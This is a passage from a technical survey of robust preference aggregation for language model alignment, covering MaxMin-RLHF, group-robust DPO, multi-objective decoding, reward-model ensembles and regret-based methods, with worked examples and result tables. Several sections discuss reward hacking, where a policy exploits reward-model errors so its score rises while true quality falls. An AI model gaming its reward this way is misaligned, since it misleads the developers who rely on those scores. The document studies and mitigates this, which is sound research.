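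A test on Qwen 2.5-7B compared the two methods, using three qualities (helpfulness, harmlessness and humour) in place of groups of people. It also included Reward Soups, a 2023 method that combines separately trained models with equal weights. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged each policy against the reference model. The table gives the percentage of wins, excluding ties.

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
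|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |

MPO had the highest minimum at both settings, beating MaxMin-RLHF by 1.7 points at β = 0.1 and by 7.0 points at β = 0.5. A score of 50% means doing no better than the reference model, and all three methods fell below that at β = 0.1, so they made the model less helpful than it was before training. MaxMin-RLHF also fell below 50% at β = 0.5, and its minimum was never higher than that of Reward Soups, which doesn't adjust its weights.

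MaxMin-RLHF's poor result may be partly due to its reward models. Wang and colleagues used three ready-made ones, and the helpfulness and harmlessness models were built on GPT-2 Large, a much smaller and older model than Qwen 2.5-7B. MPO's policies learned directly from preference data. To compare the two ways of combining preferences, a researcher would have to train the reward models and the separate policies on the same preference data, then have people judge the responses.

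## Group-robust preference optimization without reward models

Group-robust preference optimization, a 2024 method, trains the policy directly on each group's comparisons, without the per-group reward models and reinforcement learning run that MaxMin-RLHF needs. It gives extra weight to the groups whose comparisons the policy fits badly. Its acronym, GRPO, usually means group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning algorithm.

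Group-robust preference optimization does without reward models, but two other differences from MaxMin-RLHF matter more. The policy receives the group's identity as part of its input, and the method uses training loss to identify which group is worst off. Both choices change what it means to protect the worst-off group.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

The method comes from group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a way of training models that may meet a different mix of groups in use than in training. Let L_u be a model's average loss on group u's data. Ordinary training minimizes the average of these losses, weighted by group size. Group DRO minimizes

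max over u of L_u

The loss on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the L_u, so a model with a low maximum L_u does at least that well on every mixture. This guarantee does not hold if the data within a group change. *TPO*, a method from October 2026, adds further levels of robustness to group DRO and is aimed at preference data unlike the training data.

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text. A language model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on reviews (lower is better), while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% newswire had a perplexity of 43. Sorting sentences into topics and minimizing the loss on the worst sufficiently large mixture of topics lowered that perplexity by 5.5 points.

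Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that minimizing the maximum group loss does not help once a network has memorized its training data. They trained classifiers on datasets with misleading shortcuts, such as a water background behind most pictures of waterbirds. The groups were combinations of label and shortcut, and the smallest group in the bird dataset, waterbirds on land, had 56 of the 4,795 training images. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, for the worst group.

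| Dataset | Average loss, full training | Group DRO, full training | Average loss, early stopping | Group DRO, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, every group's training loss was close to zero, so the losses no longer showed which group needed more weight, and group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. Early stopping kept the losses informative, but on two datasets it lowered the worst-group accuracy of models trained on average loss. The fair comparison is therefore with the better of the fully trained and early-stopped average-loss models. Group DRO with early stopping beat that model's worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points. Its average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than that of the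 early-stopped average-loss model.

Preference training carries the same risk, because a large language model can memorize a few hundred comparisons from a small group. Sagawa and colleagues also suggest adding C/√N_u to each group's loss, where N_u is the number of examples in the group and C is a tunable constant. This gives priority to small groups, whose training loss understates their test loss the most.

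### The worst group's DPO loss

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, carry group DRO over to preferences. They start from the usual reward-model loss, calculate it separately for each group, and take the largest. They then replace the rewards with the policy's own probabilities, as DPO does. The result is

min over π of max over u of L_u(π), where L_u(π) = E_u[−log σ(β d)]

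Here E_u averages over group u's comparisons, and d is the same difference in log-odds as in the ordinary DPO loss. Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels in d, so the arbitrary zero point of those rewards can't affect which group looks worst off, as it can when raw rewards are compared.

Like the max-min objective, the problem can be written as a game between a policy and group weights λ_u. Ramesh and colleagues also describe a version that combines the largest loss with the average loss.

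### How the weights change

The algorithm assumes that each comparison belongs to one known group. With N comparisons in total, N_u of them from group u, it repeats four steps:

1. Draw a comparison from the whole dataset, so that group u comes up with probability N_u/N.
2. Calculate the loss ℓ on that comparison and multiply the group's weight by exp(τ ℓ N/N_u), where τ is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
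4. Take a gradient step that lowers ℓ, scaled by λ_u N/N_u.

The factor N/N_u corrects for group size. A group with 20% of the data is sampled one time in five, so each of its comparisons gets a weight of five.

To simplify, suppose each step uses all the data, τ is 1, and two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.7 and 0.4. The new weights are proportional to 0.5 × e^0.7 and 0.5 × e^0.4, or 1.01 and 0.75. Dividing by their sum gives 0.57 and 0.43. If the losses stayed the same, the first group's weight would reach 0.65 after two steps and 0.95 after ten. The weights therefore depend on each group's accumulated loss, and they keep changing as long as the losses differ.

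The group weights can change sharply when each update uses a single comparison. In their synthetic tests with the DPO loss, Ramesh and colleagues used τ = 0.5 and, in some cases, groups that made up 20% and 80% of the data. With these settings, one comparison with a loss of 0.7 would raise the smaller group's weight from 0.50 to 0.85, but would raise the larger group's weight from 0.50 to only 0.61.

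Anyone who implements the algorithm should check the sign of the loss, because the paper in places defines it as log σ(β d), without the minus. With that definition, the algorithm would move weight away from badly fitted groups and make the rejected responses more likely. The paper's main objective and Ramesh and colleagues' presentation slides include the minus sign.

### The convergence guarantee and the squared loss

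Ramesh and colleagues prove that the algorithm's worst-group loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The proof requires the loss to be convex in the policy's parameters, as DPO's is for log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a linear function of fixed features. Training only a language model's last layer fits this description, but training the whole network does not. The guarantee also covers only the parameters averaged over all steps, whereas the algorithm returns those from the last step.

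The full bound grows with √(N/N_min), where N_min is the size of the smallest group. If one of two groups supplies 1% of the comparisons, guaranteeing the same error takes 50 times as many steps as it would with equal groups. An alternative in the appendix samples each group equally often, which replaces N/N_min in the bound with the number of groups. Since N/N_min is never smaller than the number of groups, the alternative has a better guarantee whenever group sizes differ. Ramesh and colleagues nevertheless chose to sample in proportion to size, which they describe as the most numerically stable option.

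They also give a variant based on identity preference optimization (IPO), a 2023 alternative to DPO. When each pair has only one label, DPO can keep lowering its loss by making d larger, so training may push the policy towards certainty despite the KL penalty. IPO instead uses the squared loss

(d − 1/(2β))²

which penalizes overshooting the target as well as falling short of it. With a log-linear policy and fixed group weights, minimizing this loss is a weighted regression with an exact solution.

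The step size for the weights has to suit the size of the loss. A policy identical to the reference model has d = 0, so its DPO loss is 0.69 for every comparison. Its IPO loss is 25 when β = 0.1 and 2,500 when β = 0.01. Ramesh and colleagues used step sizes of 0.5 for DPO, 0.01 for IPO with β = 0.1, and 0.0000005 for IPO with β = 0.01.

### A policy that knows the group

Ramesh and colleagues add the group to the prompt, as a name or an index, so the policy can answer the same question differently for different groups. In their slides, they call this a group-conditioned policy. The classifiers of Sagawa and colleagues, by contrast, don't take an example's group as input.

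This removes the conflict that MaxMin-RLHF was designed to handle. In the three-response example, a group-conditioned policy with β = 0.1 can give response A to group 1 and response B to group 2, each 98% of the time, and it almost never gives the compromise response C. Each group's expected reward is then 0.99, compared with 0.56 under the shared max-min policy.

Ramesh and colleagues prove a result that makes the same point, although they present it as support for their derivation. Their Lemma 4 considers the max-min objective with each group's KL penalty inside the minimum:

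max over π of min over u of [R_u(π) − β KL_u(π ‖ π_ref)]

For a group-conditioned policy, each group's term depends only on the answers that group receives, so improving one group's answers doesn't affect the others. Giving every group its own best policy, π_u, therefore solves the problem. Summing the terms instead of taking their minimum gives the same solution, so the minimum has no effect on the policy training step.

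In Proposition 2, they conclude that a developer who uses the worst-case version of policy training still arrives at the same group-robust DPO loss. The proposition as printed in May 2024 substitutes the solution into the ordinary reward-model loss, which would produce ordinary DPO. In the proof, they instead take the largest group loss at that point, and this step is the source of all the robustness. They also call the lemma's solution "the optimal policy", although it need not be the only one, because a group above the minimum could receive somewhat worse answers without changing the objective.

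The same reasoning applies to the loss. With unlimited capacity and data, one policy could reach every group's lowest possible loss at once, and so could ordinary DPO with the group's name in the prompt. The worst-case rule matters only because real models have limited capacity, data and training time. It determines which group's comparisons get more of the training effort, but not what the model should say when everyone must get the same answer.

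The method therefore suits groups that are not people. Ramesh and colleagues suggest subjects such as mathematics and physics, where the prompts differ and no conflict arises. *FairPO* (2025) builds on their objective to train models that assign several labels to one item, a task called multi-label learning. *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes the objective among methods for training models to answer questions about EU financial regulation.

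A developer could leave the group's name out and minimize the largest loss with a shared policy. For a single pair of responses on which two groups' majorities disagree, the solution is d = 0, regardless of the groups' sizes or how lopsided their preferences are. At d = 0 both groups have a loss of 0.69, and changing d in either direction raises one group's loss. The policy therefore keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other choose the plain explanation, and the reference model gives both explanations equal probability, the trained policy does too.

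### Loss that no policy can remove

A high loss can mean that the policy serves a group badly, or that the group's choices are hard to predict. Suppose 95% of the choices in group 1 favour one response, and only 60% of the choices in group 2 do. The lowest possible DPO loss for a group that chooses one response with probability p is

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is 0.199 for group 1 and 0.673 for group 2. This floor is the group's irreducible loss. A policy that fits both groups perfectly still has a much higher loss for group 2, so the algorithm keeps raising group 2's weight. With full-batch steps and τ = 1, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.62 after one step and to 0.99 after ten, although group 2 has nothing left to gain.

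This leaves group 1 worse off if its own training is unfinished. The largest loss can't fall below 0.673, so reducing group 1's loss below that value doesn't improve the objective. Group 1's loss is already low enough when the policy implies a 52% chance that the group chooses its favourite, even though the true chance is 95%.

An indifferent group would be worse still, because its loss can't fall below 0.693, which is the loss an untrained reference model has for every group. No training could therefore improve on the reference model under the worst-case rule. The same happened with an indifferent group under several of the reward-based measures in the fourth section.

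IPO's squared loss has the same weakness. If an untrained model's loss is 1, the lowest achievable loss is 0.19 for group 1 and 0.96 for group 2.

*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (2022) proves a similar result for prediction in general, using two data sources, one without noise and one that is a fair coin flip. A model's regret on a source is how far its loss is above the lowest achievable loss for that source. Minimizing the largest loss gives a model whose worst regret is 0.21, compared with 0.03 when minimizing the largest regret. The model with the lower worst regret is not necessarily better on both sources.

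Oren and colleagues had run into the problem with real text, where training on the ordinary loss concentrated almost entirely on difficult topics such as long news stories, even where the model had little room to improve. They fitted a simple word-pair model to each topic and subtracted its loss, so each topic's score measured how far the model was from the achievable loss. The estimates of achievable loss don't have to be accurate in absolute terms, because an error shared by every topic cancels out. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) similarly minimizes the largest regret across known groups.

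Ramesh and colleagues don't subtract a baseline from each group's loss, but a developer could subtract the group's irreducible loss. Without memorization, the difference is the average KL divergence between the group's choice probabilities and those implied by the policy. Once the policy fits both groups, the difference is zero for each and the group weights stop changing. This difference corresponds to shortfall among the reward-based measures.

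The baseline is hardest to estimate for small groups. A developer could train a separate policy on each group and use its loss on held-out comparisons as the baseline. But a policy trained on few comparisons would have a high held-out loss, and subtracting too high a baseline would make the group look better served than it is. Asking several members of a group to judge the same pairs would measure their disagreement directly. It might also show that a group with 60% agreement is two groups with opposite preferences, in which case its high loss is a reason to redraw the groups.

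### Tests on two synthetic groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on a small artificial problem with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 comparisons, which they repeated with 20 random seeds. In some versions, one group had 20% of the data and the other had 80%. In others, one group was harder to learn because it compared responses close to each other, while the other group compared responses far apart. A third set combined both differences. They compared the method with ordinary DPO and IPO, and with versions of each that weight comparisons by the inverse of group size.

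In the main set-up, the group-robust methods had the lowest worst-group loss and the lowest worst-group reward error, which is how much true reward a group loses by getting the policy's top choice instead of its own. Their advantage over inverse-size weighting was larger when the groups differed in both size and how hard they were to learn than when they differed only in size, as one would expect, since that weighting already corrects for size.

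Multiplying out the published features and parameters in this set-up gives both groups the same reward for every response, so the groups don't disagree. But the features appear in a different order for each group, and the policy has to use one set of four parameters for both. The groups therefore compete for the policy's limited capacity, which is the situation that suits the method.

Another test in the appendix gives both groups the same features but different true parameters, so the policy can't tell the groups apart and has to compromise between their preferences. When the groups differed only in size, group-robust IPO did no better than inverse-size weighting. When they also differed in difficulty, it had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Group-robust DPO, however, had the lowest reward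 error of all the methods. The IPO result shows that lowering the largest loss can leave the worst-served group with worse answers, even when the true rewards are known to be comparable.

### Five countries and Gemma-2B

The larger test used Google's Gemma-2B and GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that records the share of people in each country who chose each answer. Ramesh and colleagues used data from Nigeria (572 questions), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Each prompt named the country, asked for the opinion of its people and listed the options.

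For each question, they treated the country's most common answer as the chosen response and another option, picked at random, as the rejected one. They first trained the model to give the most common answers, then compared ordinary IPO with the group-robust version over five seeds.

Group-robust IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy (the share of pairs that the model orders correctly) for the worst country, and it narrowed the gap in loss between countries. The paper shows these results only in charts, where the worst country's accuracy is roughly 70 to 75%, so the improvement is probably a few percentage points. With a tenth of the questions held out for testing, Egypt has about 57 test questions and China about 31. An accuracy of 72% on 57 questions has a standard error of about 6 points, and repeating the training doesn't reduce this error if the test questions stay the same.

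The algorithm raised the weights of the two countries that had the worst accuracy before preference training. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most data, so weighting by inverse size would have reduced its influence. This is some evidence that adaptive weighting can identify a badly served group that isn't a minority.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those weights. The Gemma test has no inverse-size or equally weighted baseline. The two methods also used different learning rates. Ordinary IPO lowered its rate when the average validation loss stopped improving, while the robust version lowered its rate when the worst group's validation loss stopped improving. Ordinary IPO might have done better for the worst country if the researchers had tuned it for that.

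The task also differs from serving people who disagree, because the model predicts only the most common opinion in a named country. A 51% majority counts the same as a 95% one, and people with less common views have no influence. In both the synthetic and the survey data, the response with the higher reward or the larger share always wins the comparison, so these tests couldn't show how the method behaves when one group's choices are noisier than another's.

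Ramesh and colleagues say that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups supply similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn. If the groups differ only in size, inverse-size weighting is simpler and did nearly as well in the synthetic tests. Adaptive weights are most useful when more training effort would improve the model's performance on a group, but a high loss alone doesn't identify such a group.

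## Taking the minimum over objectives and over copies of a reward model

Developers also use the max-min formula for two purposes unrelated to groups of people: balancing qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and guarding against errors in a reward model. The mathematics barely changes, but a low score means something different in each case.

### What the lowest score means

In the three-response example, A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.6 on both. If each reward represents the preferences of a different group of people, both can be correct, because one group loves A and the other finds it useless. Choosing C is then a decision about fairness, and collecting more comparisons won't remove the disagreement.

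If the rewards measure helpfulness and harmlessness, one person may care about both, and C is a matter of balance. Taking the minimum assumes that a surplus of one quality can't make up for a lack of another. This assumption is plausible for harmlessness but less so for humour.

If the rewards come from two models trained to estimate the same preference, at least one of them is wrong about A and at least one is wrong about B. C is then the cautious choice. Better data should make the two models agree, and once they do, the minimum equals the reward they both assign. Averaging is also less controversial here because it is a standard way to reduce noise in estimates of one reward, while averaging over groups requires deciding how much each group counts.

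A developer could combine these uses by training several reward models for each group, taking the lowest score within each group, and then finding the group whose lowest score is smallest. But reward models trained on few comparisons tend to disagree more, which lowers their minimum. A small group would then look worse off partly because the developer knows less about it.

### Finding the weights while generating

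Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, take the minimum over objectives while the model writes its response, without retraining the model. Their method, robust multi-objective decoding (RMOD), uses a value function for each objective. This is a network that reads an unfinished response and predicts what reward the finished one would get if the reference model wrote the rest. For each new block of text z, the method looks for the policy that maximizes

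min over g of E[V_g(z)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where V_g(z) is the predicted reward for objective g after adding z. The algorithm approximates the solution in four steps:

1. Sample 16 possible continuations, each 16 tokens long, from the reference model.
2. Predict every objective's reward for each continuation.
3. Start with equal weights on the objectives and adjust them repeatedly, to approximate the weights that minimize the dual problem.
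4. Add the continuation with the highest weighted value to the response, and start again.

The weights can therefore change in the middle of a response. In one example, RMOD put most of the weight on truthfulness for the first two blocks and then moved some of it to safety.

The weight update as printed does not quite solve the dual. It multiplies each sample by its probability under the reference model, but the samples already come from that model, so the probability is counted twice. It also changes each objective's weight in proportion to the weight times the value, when the change should be proportional to the value alone. Suppose two objectives have values of 2 and 1 for every continuation. If the code rescales the weights to sum to one, they settle at 1/3 and 2/3, but the worst-case weights are 0 and 1.

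Son and colleagues report that a weak KL penalty concentrates the weights on one objective and a strong penalty leaves them nearly equal. But in the exact problem, a very strong penalty keeps the policy at the reference model, so all the weight goes to whichever objective is lowest under that model. The printed update may explain the reported pattern, because it starts from equal weights and takes larger steps when the penalty is weak.

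### Costs and scores against equal weights

The main test used Google's Gemma-2-2b-it and 1,024 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table compares RMOD's worst-case reward with that of the same decoding method using fixed, equal weights.

| Continuations sampled per block | Worst-case weights (RMOD) | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
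| 8 | 1.13 | 0.95 |
| 16 | 1.27 | 1.12 |

RMOD did better every time, and it did as well with 8 continuations as equal weights did with 16. Finding the weights takes little extra time, since RMOD needed 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens and equal weights needed 3.14. But both took about ten times as long as the reference model, which needed 0.32 seconds. To avoid this slowdown, Son and colleagues fine-tuned a model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts. That model runs at the reference model's speed and had a worst-case reward of 1.00.

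Son and colleagues give average scores for each objective only in charts. On the UltraFeedback dataset, where they used five objectives, equal weights improved the other four but reduced safety. RMOD raised safety, with what they describe as a minimal trade-off elsewhere. When they left safety out, RMOD had a higher average reward than equal weights on all four remaining objectives. A method that exactly maximized the equally weighted sum couldn't score lower on all four, so some of RMOD's advantage must come from approximations, such as errors in the value functions or choosing one block at a time.

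GPT-4o also judged the responses to the Anthropic prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the worst-case comparison with the reference model, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. With 1,024 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

The minimum did worse in another comparison, where Son and colleagues sampled 16 complete responses and used the reward models directly to pick one. Picking the response with the highest minimum reward won 52.6% of the time by GPT-4o's worst-case standard, while picking the one with the highest average won 57.0%. Ignoring harmlessness and picking the most helpful response won 58.5%, almost as much as RMOD. They attribute the minimum's poor result to over-optimizing the harmlessness reward model, which was built on GPT-2 Large. Taking the minimum makes the choice depend most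 on whichever reward model gives the lowest scores, and that model may be a bad one.

### When one objective cannot be raised

Suppose every continuation scores 0.2 on one objective and between 0.5 and 0.9 on helpfulness. Then the minimum is 0.2 whatever the model writes. As with an indifferent group, the exact solution with a KL penalty is the reference model, and helpfulness gets no weight.

This should happen more often with single prompts than with averages over many. Most answers to a request for a soup recipe are about equally harmless, but the harmlessness model may still score them below the helpfulness model's range. RMOD finds new weights for every block, so one such prompt is enough to cause the problem. A method that first averages over prompts uses the same weights for all of them. Harmlessness then adds about the same amount to the score of every response to the soup prompt,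 so the ranking depends on helpfulness.

RMOD's last step offers some protection. If one objective's true value is the same for every continuation, it cancels out of the comparison, and any weight left on helpfulness determines the choice. But predicted values contain errors, and with 5% of the weight on helpfulness, a difference of 0.4 in helpfulness adds only 0.02 to the weighted score. An error of just over 0.02 in the other objective can then reverse the choice. Son and colleagues don't discuss this case. Using shortfalls instead of rewards would solve the problem, as it does for indifferent groups.

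An objective can also look impossible to raise when a separate problem is lowering its score. Tsoi and Dönmez trained models on pairs of UltraFeedback objectives with several fixed weightings, and the second objective fell below the reference model's score every time. The responses were long and repetitive, some averaging about 970 words. Both objectives' scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 when the researchers generated new responses from the same models with controls on repetition, a problem that shifting weight towards the low objective would not have fixed.

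### Copies of one reward model

Policy training searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Researchers call the exploitation of these mistakes reward hacking. Its usual sign is that the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether using several copies of a reward model could prevent overoptimization. A 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled pairs of responses in place of human annotators. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then trained five much smaller reward models on the same labels. These copies differed only in the random starting values of their output layer and the order of their training data.

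The researchers combined the five scores for each response using the average, the minimum, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. The argument for the minimum is that a single copy can raise the average by greatly overrating a bad response, but the minimum rises only if all five copies overrate it. If each copy independently has a 20% chance of overrating a given bad response, all five overrate it about 0.03% of the time.

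A long enough search will still find responses that fool all five copies. Among 12,500 bad responses, there would be about four. Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to a prompt and picked the one with the highest combined score. With noisy labels, choosing by the average eventually picked worse responses as the number of samples grew, but choosing by the minimum or with the variance penalty did not. Still, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single reward model, so much of the benefit seems to come from having five models, however the developer combines them.

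With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced reward hacking but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a strength of 0.01 to either one was enough to stop it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which noticeably reduced performance.

As with groups, the minimum also requires the copies' scores to have a common zero point, whereas the average doesn't.

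### Errors that every copy shares

If every copy overrates long answers, so does their minimum. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that disagreement between models can reveal an error specific to one of them but not one they all share. It cites a 2023 study by Eisenstein and others in which shared errors remained after ensembling. Ensembles in that line of work helped most when their members already differed before reward-model training, which was not true of Coste and colleagues' copies.

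Adding more copies does little if their errors are correlated. When the errors have equal variance and every pair has correlation ρ, the average of k models is as accurate as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five models are worth 1.7 independent models, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a more optimistic result for averages in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Under assumptions they call mild, training on the average of n reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward at a rate of 1/√n. The theorem does not cover the minimum, and it requires the models' errors to average out. If every model overrates length by the same amount, their average does too, however large n is.

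*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows that an ensemble can fail when its members share errors. Its method trains a language model on other models' judgements of its answers, without giving it the correct solutions. Using several evaluators made the reward smoother than using one, and accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising, and the same happened with a single evaluator. Taking the minimum could have helped only if at least one evaluator had not made the same errors as the others.

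In practice, more varied models usually need more compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews earlier ensembles that save computation by sharing one network and giving each member its own linear output layer. In one comparison from that review, these were less effective against reward hacking than ensembles whose members each had a small trained adapter. This fits the argument about shared errors, since members that share more of the network have fewer ways to differ.

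### Disagreement between annotators as a risk

Annotators can disagree about a response even when nobody has made a mistake. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, treat this disagreement as a risk to limit when choosing among finished responses. Their method needs neither retraining nor group labels. It gives each response y the score

V(y) = −(1/κ) log E[exp(−κ R(y))]

where R(y) is how satisfied a randomly chosen person would be, and κ sets the degree of caution. As κ approaches zero, V approaches the average satisfaction, and as κ grows, V approaches the satisfaction of the least satisfied person. The formula is also a worst case, because V is the lowest average that an opponent can produce by changing how much each person counts while paying a KL penalty of strength 1/κ.

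In the three-response example with an 80/20 split, response A averages 0.8. Its score is 0.70 at κ = 1 and 0.32 at κ = 5, while C always scores 0.6. The method switches from A to C when κ passes about 1.9. Unlike max-min over groups, the method depends on group size. If only 1% of people disliked A, its score at κ = 5 would be 0.82, and the method would still choose it.

Zou and colleagues also define a risk premium, which is the average satisfaction minus V. A developer can cap it or subtract a multiple of it from the score. A cap can exclude a good response, because people can disagree about a response that is bad for nobody. Suppose D is worth 0.9 to the 80% and 0.6 to the 20%. At κ = 5 its risk premium is 0.046, so a cap of 0.04 would exclude D and leave C, although D is better for most people and no worse for the rest. Choosing by V alone would always favor D over C.

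The paper's second reason to avoid controversial responses is that their average quality is harder to estimate. With n ratings per response, the penalty for this uncertainty is proportional to the standard deviation of the ratings divided by √n, so it shrinks toward zero as ratings accumulate, while the penalty for disagreement in V remains.

Developers rarely have several human ratings for every candidate response, so DARC perturbs a reward model's scoring and uses the spread of the scores as a stand-in for human disagreement. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees for human ratings don't carry over directly to this stand-in, and they compare it with the disagreement in held-out human ratings. A developer should repeat that check on new data, since the spread can be large where people agree or small where they disagree. On prompts with high disagreement, people rated DARC's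 choices higher on average than the baseline's, and their ratings varied less.

### Worst-case regret instead of worst-case reward

Protecting against every possible error can make a policy too cautious to benefit from what the reward model gets right. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose minimizing the worst-case regret, where regret is a policy's shortfall from the best policy for a given set of possible true rewards. A bound on the Wasserstein distance limits how far the true rewards may be from the estimates. For one prompt, the version used in training requires the absolute errors, summed over all responses, to be at most δ.

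Suppose a reward model scores A at 1, C at 0.6 and B at 0, and δ is 1. Without a KL penalty, the three approaches choose these policies:

| What the policy optimizes | Probability of A, B, C | Reward if the scores are right | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reward model's scores | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
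| Worst-case regret | 0.7, 0, 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

For the worst-case reward, the most damaging error lowers the true reward of the most likely response by δ, so the penalty is δ times the policy's largest probability. This favours spreading probability evenly, even between responses with different scores. For the worst-case regret, the most damaging error raises the reward of a response that already scores well but that the policy gives too little probability. The policy therefore moves probability first to the responses that score closest to A, and keeps more on A.

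Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses in the same order as the true rewards, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case-reward policy's. But in reward hacking, the reward model typically ranks responses in the wrong order, and the theorem doesn't cover that case.

To train a language model, they add a bonus to the reward in group relative policy optimization. The bonus approximates the regret correction using a group of sampled responses, and its size grows as the policy moves away from the initial model. They tested the method on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with one reward model for training and a larger one for evaluation. The table shows each method's highest improvement in the larger reward model's score during training, averaged over five seeds.

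| Method | Highest improvement |
|---|---|
| Worst-case regret, full method | 1.43 |
| Group relative policy optimization | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response only | 1.17 |
| Ensemble average minus a disagreement penalty | 1.00 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 |

Worst-case reward came last of these methods, which supports the complaint that it is too cautious. The simpler regret method also did worse than PPO, so the gain depends on how the bonus is calculated as well as on using regret. Wang and colleagues used the same larger reward model to set the initial size of the bonus, tune other settings, and judge the results. Without such a model, a developer would need another reliable measure of quality.

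Both ensembles did worse than a single reward model, contrary to the results of Coste and colleagues. The comparison uses peak scores, which a developer would get only by stopping training at the best moment, so it doesn't show how much each method would deteriorate afterwards, when an ensemble should help most. It also leaves out the minimum over an ensemble.

The true reward in this method is an average over all users. The method therefore guards against errors in estimating that average, but it gives no priority to a group that fares badly when the average is maximized.

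## What worst-case aggregation costs, and rules between the average and the minimum

Raising the lowest score can greatly lower everyone else's reward. The size of the loss depends on how sharply the groups conflict and on how much the worst-off group can gain. Several other rules give that group priority but still take the other groups' rewards into account.

### One percent against ninety-nine

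Suppose 99% of people give response A a reward of 1 and the other 1% give it 0, while everyone gives response B a reward of 0.1. Without a KL penalty, the max-min policy always answers B, because any probability on A lowers the minority's expected reward. Compared with always answering A, this lowers the average reward from 0.99 to 0.1, with 99% of people losing 0.9 each and the other 1% gaining 0.1 each.

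The max-min choice would be the same even if the minority were one person in a million. The size of the majority's loss also doesn't affect the choice, as long as the majority doesn't end up below the minority. In their paper on MPO, Wang and colleagues write that, in general, if one reward is lower than the others for every response, the max-min policy depends largely on that reward alone.

A KL penalty makes the result less extreme. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives A and B equal probability, the max-min policy answers B 73% of the time, and the average reward is 0.34. This effect depends on the reference model and nearly disappears at β = 0.01.

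Defenders of max-min reply that if group size decided every conflict, a 1% group would lose on every prompt where it disagreed with the majority, even though its members might depend on the model as much as anyone else. They add that the number of people who hold a preference still matters within each group, because a group's reward is an average over its members.

Another reply is that the rewards may understate the harm to the minority. If A gave dangerous advice to people with a rare illness, its true value to them would be far below 0. Once it fell below −89, the average would also favour B. Preference comparisons don't record how much a choice matters, so a developer could use max-min to guard against missing a harm like this. If the minority's complaint turns out to be minor, though, max-min sacrifices a lot of value to the majority for little benefit.

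A developer can also keep the worst-case rule but apply it to each group's shortfall from its best possible reward, instead of to raw rewards. The best possible reward is 1 for the majority and 0.1 for the minority. Minimizing the larger shortfall gives a policy that answers A 90% of the time and B 10%, which leaves each group 0.09 below its best. The average reward is then 0.90, although the minority gets only 0.01. Most of the loss in average reward in this example therefore comes from comparing raw rewards.

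### Measured losses in average reward

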